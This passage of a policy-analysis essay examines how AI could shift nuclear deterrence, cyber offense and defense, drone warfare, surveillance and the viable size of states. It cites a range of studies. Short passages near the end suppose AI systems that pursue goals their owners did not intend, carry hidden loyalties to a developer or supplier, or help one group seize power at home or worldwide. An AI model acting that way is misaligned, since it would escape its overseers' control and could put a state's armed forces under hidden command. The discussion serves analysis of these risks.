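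Pimpale thinks they could. Star trackers, which measure a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing. He expects larger savings in military work, which involves more paperwork and requires staff with security clearances.

Real missile defense starts from a much worse cost ratio than ten to one. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's. That is about $70 billion for each of North Korea's roughly 50 warheads. A tenfold cut would bring the cost to $7 billion per warhead, still far more than North Korea is likely to pay for another missile.

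However, a rich enough attacker does not need a favorable cost ratio. If its economy had grown to ten times the size of its rival's, it could spend $5 for every $1 its rival spends and still use only half as large a share of its income. Growth and cheaper weapons together therefore threaten deterrence more than either would alone.

A lagging state could respond by building more silos, submarines and launchers, although it might run out of money first. It could sabotage the leader's AI projects, but only before the gap became too large. Or it could propose a treaty limiting interceptors and satellites, which Pimpale thinks the leader would have little reason to sign. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading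 states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognizable.

### Why a first strike would remain a gamble

To avoid retaliation, an attacker has to destroy every part of an arsenal, and small chances of failure add up. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of destroying all the submarines, and the same chance each for all the mobile launchers and all the silos. If these chances are independent, it has about an 86 percent chance of destroying everything and a 14 percent chance of retaliation. In the earlier example of a large state and its small nuclear-armed neighbor, conquest was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 1.4 percent. To meet that threshold, the attacker would need more than a 99.5 percent chance of success against each part.

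No leader could be sure of having reached such a figure, because a government can practice parts of the operation but cannot rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal. Fearon argues that even an AGI could not reliably estimate the odds, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right and nobody would have real data on the whole sequence. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe the claim, or might believe it and still not act.

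American leaders had a chance to exploit their nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949 but did not take it. They did not want another war and doubted that the public would accept a surprise attack. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and little fallout, which he estimates could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate applies only if the strike succeeds. If the target's surviving weapons reached the attacker's cities, deaths would again be in the millions.

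Strategists also disagree about how complete a strike must be. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On the second view, AI could make a great difference even if it never made a perfect strike possible, because it could make American threats to escalate more believable.

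Fearon compares conflict between conventional armies to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may outbid a much stronger opponent. A better drone or a larger economy would therefore help a state much less in a conflict between nuclear powers than in a conventional one.

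Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that superior intelligence would produce easy victories, even if nuclear weapons were not a factor. Germany defeated France in 1940 by taking a risk that could have left its army cut off in the Ardennes. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Armies that behave unpredictably also limit what any opponent can anticipate.

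According to these arguments, a successful disarming strike is unlikely as long as the defender keeps adapting. The arguments are weaker if AI improves faster than the defender can respond. Rivals could see a fleet of interceptors under construction and would probably have years to prepare, but they might not notice that an enemy had become much better at analyzing data it already collected. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods could arise this way, though he expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the leading state down.

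Fear of a disarming strike can cause harm even if no strike comes. Governments that doubt their deterrent may build more weapons, prepare to launch them on shorter warning or let junior officers fire them, and each of these makes an accident more likely. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might first attack the rival's data centers, chip factories or researchers. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger would be a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead, and that a faster, more open race could reduce that danger. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety.

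### Why an early advantage for attackers may not last

Even a real advantage for attackers could be temporary, because the balance can shift toward the defender as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show how this could happen in cyberattacks as well as in the ground invasions described earlier.

In their cyberattack model, a defender's software contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them separately, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, and neither is greater than N, the expected number of usable flaws is

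A × (N − D) ÷ N.

The table applies this to software with ten flaws. An attacker can never find more than ten, so effort beyond that adds nothing.

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search only a little for flaws, they tend to find different ones, and more searching mainly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of them, even an attacker with twice the resources has none left to exploit. AI tools would increase the searching on both sides, and if they also tended to find the same flaws, the defender would benefit sooner.

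A wave of successful cyberattacks soon after such tools appear is therefore poor evidence that attackers will keep their advantage, because the model predicts such a wave even when the defender eventually wins. But the advantage shifts to the defender only if the defender also invests. If the defender's effort stays at 5 while the attacker's rises to 10, the attacker keeps five usable flaws indefinitely. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, whereas real software changes constantly.

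Missile defense probably does not follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that when a warship defends itself with interceptors, the attacker keeps benefiting as both sides add more missiles and interceptors. If each interceptor works 80 percent of the time and the ship fires one at each missile, on average two of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100. The ship cannot block every path by adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If the same is true of defending a country, larger numbers on both sides would help the state launching missiles. This would support deterrence, because it would help a state retaliate after a first strike.

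The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to submarines, which Garfinkel and Dafoe do not analyze. An attacker attempting a disarming strike has to cover every stretch of sea, because the defender's submarines could hide in any gap. A few more sensors would make little difference, but enough of them might eventually close all the gaps. Pimpale's argument depends on AI making sensors cheap enough for that.

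These models cover only growth in the number of weapons or tools a state already has. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that new kinds of weapons are much harder to predict, because armies discover how to use them partly by trial and error. AI's greatest effect on war might come from one of these new weapons.

### Siege cannon, Qin and what is different about AI

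Siege cannon are the closest historical parallel to a temporary lead in AI. They had a clear advantage for ninety years, which was long enough for Charles VII to retake Normandy but not for any ruler to conquer most of Europe. Some defenses against cannon were cheap, such as Pisa's bank of earth, and netting and decoy trucks could be similarly cheap defenses against AI. In both cases, the outcome depends on how much the leading state can conquer before the others adapt.

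If several states get similar AI, Qin is a better guide. Its rivals had much the same weapons, but Qin was better at turning land and people into armies. Fearon expects something similar with AGI, and suggests that its most important military effect may depend on who uses it to make their arms industry far more efficient. To do that, a government would have to reorganize factories, contracts and armed forces against the wishes of people who benefit from the existing arrangements. Shang Yang faced that problem when he took privileges away from Qin's nobles.

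Neither comparison accounts for how quickly AI could advance. Qin's rivals had about a century to copy its reforms or ally against it. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, other governments might have no time to change their armies or find allies. The leading state would also have to learn to use its new abilities in that time, which governments have rarely done quickly.

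Another difference is that a state with nuclear weapons may be able to destroy its attacker's cities even if it is losing the war. Lords whose castles fell to cannon could not do this to the king, and the last states that Qin conquered could not do it to Qin. An advantage that would once have been enough for conquest may produce only a long and dangerous standoff against a nuclear-armed state.

Gunners could desert with or without their cannon, but an advanced AI system might itself pursue goals its owners did not intend. It might also have hidden loyalties, a risk that Fearon cites from work on how leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officers could use AI to seize power at home. In the first case, the government that built the system might not control the resulting advantage. In the second, one person might take control of the state before it could dominate other states.

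Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that enemies could find and exploit. Such failures would be most dangerous in systems connected to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) supports keeping humans involved in launch decisions but calls this insufficient. Nuclear-armed governments have not yet held sustained discussions about how to apply or enforce that principle.

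## Would AI favor larger or smaller states?

AI could change the smallest size at which a state can defend itself and the largest territory one government can hold, even if no government ever uses it to conquer a rival. The most advanced AI is extremely expensive, which favors large states. But slightly older AI is much cheaper, and outnumbered armies use cheap drones against larger ones, so both could help small states. AI might also let a ruler control more people with fewer soldiers and officials, which would increase the territory one government can hold.

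### What it costs to lead

Companies train an AI model on thousands of specialized chips and then need more chips to run it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. If each needs about one kilowatt, including cooling, they use as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the leading cloud companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. The US Defense Department's research, development and testing budget for 2025 was about $140 billion.

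*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. That is about $3 per person in the United States and more than $2,500 per person in Iceland. Many medium-sized countries could afford one such run, but they would struggle to pay for a larger one every year, along with data centers that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

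This expense raises the minimum viable size of a state only if a state needs leading AI to defend itself. Pruet and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. If AI improves gradually with computing power, the weaker country would have somewhat worse AI and might compensate with terrain or allies. But if an important ability appears only above a very high threshold of computing power, perhaps only the United States and China could reach it. Other countries would then risk military irrelevance unless they could negotiate some protection. If the threshold is very low, small groups with no territory could develop weapons that threaten states.

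Military planning could have such a threshold. Suppose one country's system can reliably look five decisions ahead, and a supply route that seems attractive leads to disaster at the sixth. An enemy whose system looks eight decisions ahead can set this trap. More computing power doesn't help the first country until its system can look six decisions ahead, and then it helps a great deal.

OpenAI's paper does not measure how much computing power adds to a country's strength, and the company gains if governments see computing power as a vital national resource. The paper proposes that researchers start by tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain, and how quickly a government could take over computers in an emergency. It also warns that a state could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed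 for the paper, thought AI's effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed the technology. That could help a small state with a flexible government, such as Estonia, which moved most of its public services online long before larger countries did.

### Free models and scarce chips

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best of these open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. A four-month lag can still mean a substantial difference in ability. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

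The lag may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

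Catching up in AI can take much less computing power than leading. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model from January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Kimi took about 1/86 as much computing power, although it labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. A small state that can download Kimi for free does not have to train its own model.

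But a country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. If two countries have the same model and one has a hundred times as many chips, that country can run about a hundred times as many copies, so it can test more weapon designs or search more software for flaws. AISI's prices for long simulated cyberattacks give a sense of what running a model costs. Each attack used 100 million *tokens*, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

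| Model | Cost of one attack | Cost of 100,000 attacks a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $3.1 billion |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $1.7 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open, got less far) | $1.19 | $43 million |

A small country could easily afford a few thousand attacks, but running GLM-5.2 at the largest scale in the table would cost roughly as much as Estonia's armed forces. These prices also apply only if someone is willing to rent out the chips. In a war or under an export ban, a country might have only the chips already on its territory.

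Defending against hackers may require less computing power, because countries use much of the same software. When a company fixes a flaw in its web browser, Iceland gets the same fix as the United States. Users remain vulnerable until they install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A small state can afford such attacks too, but it can protect itself only if its people and companies update their software quickly.

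Small states also depend on companies that choose to give their models away. Most of the leading open models in Epoch's data come from a few Chinese developers, who could stop publishing them or be ordered to stop.

### Can cheap drones protect a small state?

An explosive drone that sends video back to its pilot can cost only a few hundred dollars. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment in the war in Ukraine. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's video-guided attack drones never reached their targets. Even so, if disabling a tank takes 20 drones at $500 each, the defender spends $10,000 to stop a vehicle worth millions.

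Before these small drones became common, many analysts expected drones to help attackers. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2021), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues objected that most of the literature had assumed this without testing it. They concluded that drones had not favored attack, narrowed the gap between strong and weak, or replaced close combat. Their longer article, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), examined wars in western Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones were vulnerable to attack from the air and the ground, needed expensive equipment and trained operators, and could not hit forces that hid well. In Nagorno-Karabakh, drones helped the larger and richer side, Azerbaijan.

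These conclusions apply better to large, long-endurance drones, which cost millions of dollars, than to the small ones later used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) warned in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* that large drones are vulnerable, but an army that loses a $500 drone can send another. Their point about hiding has still held up, since soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have survived by spreading out, digging in and covering roads with nets.

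Skeptics still deny that drones have transformed war. War on the Rocks' *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024) acknowledged that drones were everywhere over the front lines but rejected the idea that they would decide the war. The Modern War Institute at West Point compares the excitement about drones to earlier enthusiasm for gunpowder, machine guns and tanks, which became useful additions to existing armies without making older forces obsolete. The comparison with gunpowder is not reassuring for small states, because cannon deprived many lords of the protection of their castles even without replacing infantry.

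The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites Amos Fox's argument that drones have been strategically irrelevant in Ukraine and Gaza because they cannot take or hold ground, seal borders or protect civilians. Part of this objection supports the view that drones favor small defenders, since a small state does not need to take its neighbor's land. But it must still seal its border, and drones that slow an invader also make it hard to recover lost land.

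Ukraine also had room to retreat. The fifth of the country that Russia held at the end of 2025 is more than twice the area of Estonia. An invader might overrun a country that small before the defender's drones had done much damage. More broadly, *The drone revolution?* notes that most studies of drones in military campaigns cover American interventions, which offer few lessons for other countries.

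The evidence that small defenders benefit is stronger at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy left by the spring of 2022, but its missiles and explosive drone boats sank several Russian warships and drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base in Crimea. Russia could still fire missiles from farther away.

Long-range drones could remove one advantage of large states. In the earlier example of a circular polity, a larger state has less border to defend for each square kilometer of territory. If drones can hit any power station or factory, every state has to defend its whole area, so the cost of defense per square kilometer no longer falls as a state grows. However, a large state can move some of its factories out of range, which a small state may be unable to do.

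AI could help small states most by replacing drone pilots. Mass armies favored countries with large populations. But if one person could direct a hundred drones, a rich state of two million people could field a much larger force than its population now allows. Its strength would depend on money and factories, much as the strength of city-states that hired mercenaries depended on money. It would also need a reliable supply of motors, batteries and chips. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have bought many of their drone parts from China.

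### Rulers who need fewer soldiers and officials

In August 1991, Soviet officials who wanted to stop the republics from gaining more independence sent tanks into Moscow. The coup's leaders had an enormous army, but they could not make it fight for them. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. The Soviet Union dissolved in December.

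Forethought argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, and that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him first, or a developer might secretly make them loyal to someone else. Forethought also notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a ruler might not need to automate the whole army. But a coup changes who governs a state without moving its borders, so loyal machines would allow larger states only if they could also keep distant provinces from breaking away.

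Surveillance is the easiest part to automate. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 180,000 informers, or roughly one in every 60 people. If a government recorded 10,000 words a day from each of ten million people, it would collect about 133 billion tokens a day, which GLM-5.2 could process for about $22 million a year at the price in the table. Even at ten times that price, this would cost less than employing 8,000 officials at $30,000 a year.

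Some evidence suggests that this kind of surveillance works. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. But information alone did not save East Germany. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, yet the police in Leipzig did not fire on a huge demonstration in October 1989, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

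Loyal AI could also make provinces cheaper to administer. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that companies stop growing partly because people with different aims find it hard to work together. The number of pairs who might come into conflict grows faster than the number of people, so ten officials form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If every worker were a copy of an AI that followed one person's wishes, most of this difficulty would disappear. Dai suggests that a country could put its whole economy under such a system and outcompete countries that refused to.

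His argument applies to governors as well as managers. An AI governor loyal to the center would not need to be moved every few years, as the Mughal emperor Akbar's commanders did. In the earlier example, when the cost of control rose half as fast with distance, a ruler could hold four times the area without losing money on any district.

Even with loyal AI officials, a central government would need to know what is happening in each district, and people have reasons to hide their income or their opinions. Identical AI officials might all make the same mistake. An empire that relied on them could collapse suddenly, because a rebel who gained control of the command system might win the whole army at once. Forethought considers hacking a plausible route to a coup for much the same reason.

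*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a common view that armored horsemen favored autocracy and that guns later gave power back to ordinary people, because governments needed so many of them as soldiers. Robot soldiers and smart weapons could reverse that change by letting governments ignore mass protests and identify dissenters cheaply.

One reader of the essay objected that pikemen, longbowmen and guns had clearly overtaken cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow. Another reader thought the decisive group had been skilled soldiers who had the means to organize, not the mass of peasants. If so, trained drone pilots might gain political power, at least until AI replaced them.

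The longest exchange in the comments was about occupation. A critic of the essay argued that drones can win battles but cannot persuade people to accept a new government, and that insurgents can make a modern economy nearly worthless to an occupier. A defender replied that a ruler with robot miners and factory workers would no longer need the population's cooperation. The critic answered that no practical number of robots could protect the mines from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel them. If so, the size of the largest state a ruler could hold might depend on how much violence he would use, as well as on how much of the economy he could automate.

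No state has yet tested this. Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the most serious ones also require governments and armies to use that AI widely.

### Would states merge, or depend on a supplier?

If AI raises the minimum viable size of a state, small states do not have to disappear. Some might merge formally, as Bavaria did when it joined the German Empire. The high fixed cost of advanced AI is the main reason to expect mergers, but states can share that cost without merging. Members of the European Union, for example, already buy supercomputers together. States that share costs would need to avoid the quarrels over money that weakened the Hanseatic League.

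Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a coalition of democracies that would develop AGI together. The coalition would be closer to an alliance than to a merger, and its agreement would expire after some years so that members could negotiate a better one. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted partly by population. If each country had one vote instead, about a hundred small members would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. A country could gain power under a system of one vote per person by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

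States could also keep their borders and seats at the United Nations while depending on a foreign AI supplier. Ukraine has already experienced this kind of dependence with other technologies. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate. Both decisions limited how Ukraine could defend itself, without taking any of its territory.

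Dependence on AI could go further, because a supplier's system might collect taxes, run the electricity grid and direct weapons. The supplier could raise the price, change the system or turn it off. Garrisons in Italian citadels gave France and Spain similar power over the princes they protected, but a data center abroad is less visible than a garrison. If military systems were secretly designed to obey their supplier, the dependent government might not learn who controlled its army until a crisis.

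Open models offer some protection against dependence on a supplier. AISI notes that providers cannot change or withdraw a model once users have downloaded it. If its supplier cut it off, a government with its own copy and chips would lose only later improvements, though it would eventually have to replace the chips. Better evidence of this dependence would come from contracts, ownership of data centers, and tests of how long a government could function without its supplier, since counting states or measuring territorial concentration would not reveal it.

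The comments on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* include another reason states might survive with less independence. A powerful country may only want to destroy its enemy's air defenses and weapons factories, and bomb them again whenever the enemy rebuilds, which would not require an occupation. The defeated state would keep its territory but lose much of its ability to choose its own policies.

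### Could one authority govern the world for good?

Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to solve the world's major coordination problems. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, points out that no empire or ideology has governed all of humanity, and that none that tried has lasted.

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought explains how the first group to build AGI might become a world government without setting out to. The group's board would decide whose instructions the AI followed. If the AI improved itself quickly enough, the group could gain a decisive strategic advantage and stop anyone else from developing similar AI. Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves and for how long, and on whether the leading group can manage without outside help.

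Open models are only months behind the leading ones, which makes this outcome less likely for now because a leader has little time to act before rivals catch up. That could change once AI does most AI research, since four months might then bring much more progress. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world authority, because its own government could seize it. A coalition of governments would face fewer strong opponents and might control the whole supply of advanced chips.

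An authority of this kind would also have to last. The First Emperor's state broke up within a few years of his death, but Forethought suggests that AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely. Nobody has shown that an AI system would keep the same goals for decades while each version trained the next.

Other countries could try to stop the leading state by threatening war, and nuclear weapons make such threats harder to ignore. They could also withhold parts and equipment for making chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives a country of 18 million people some power over much larger ones. That power would disappear if the leading state learned to build the machines itself.
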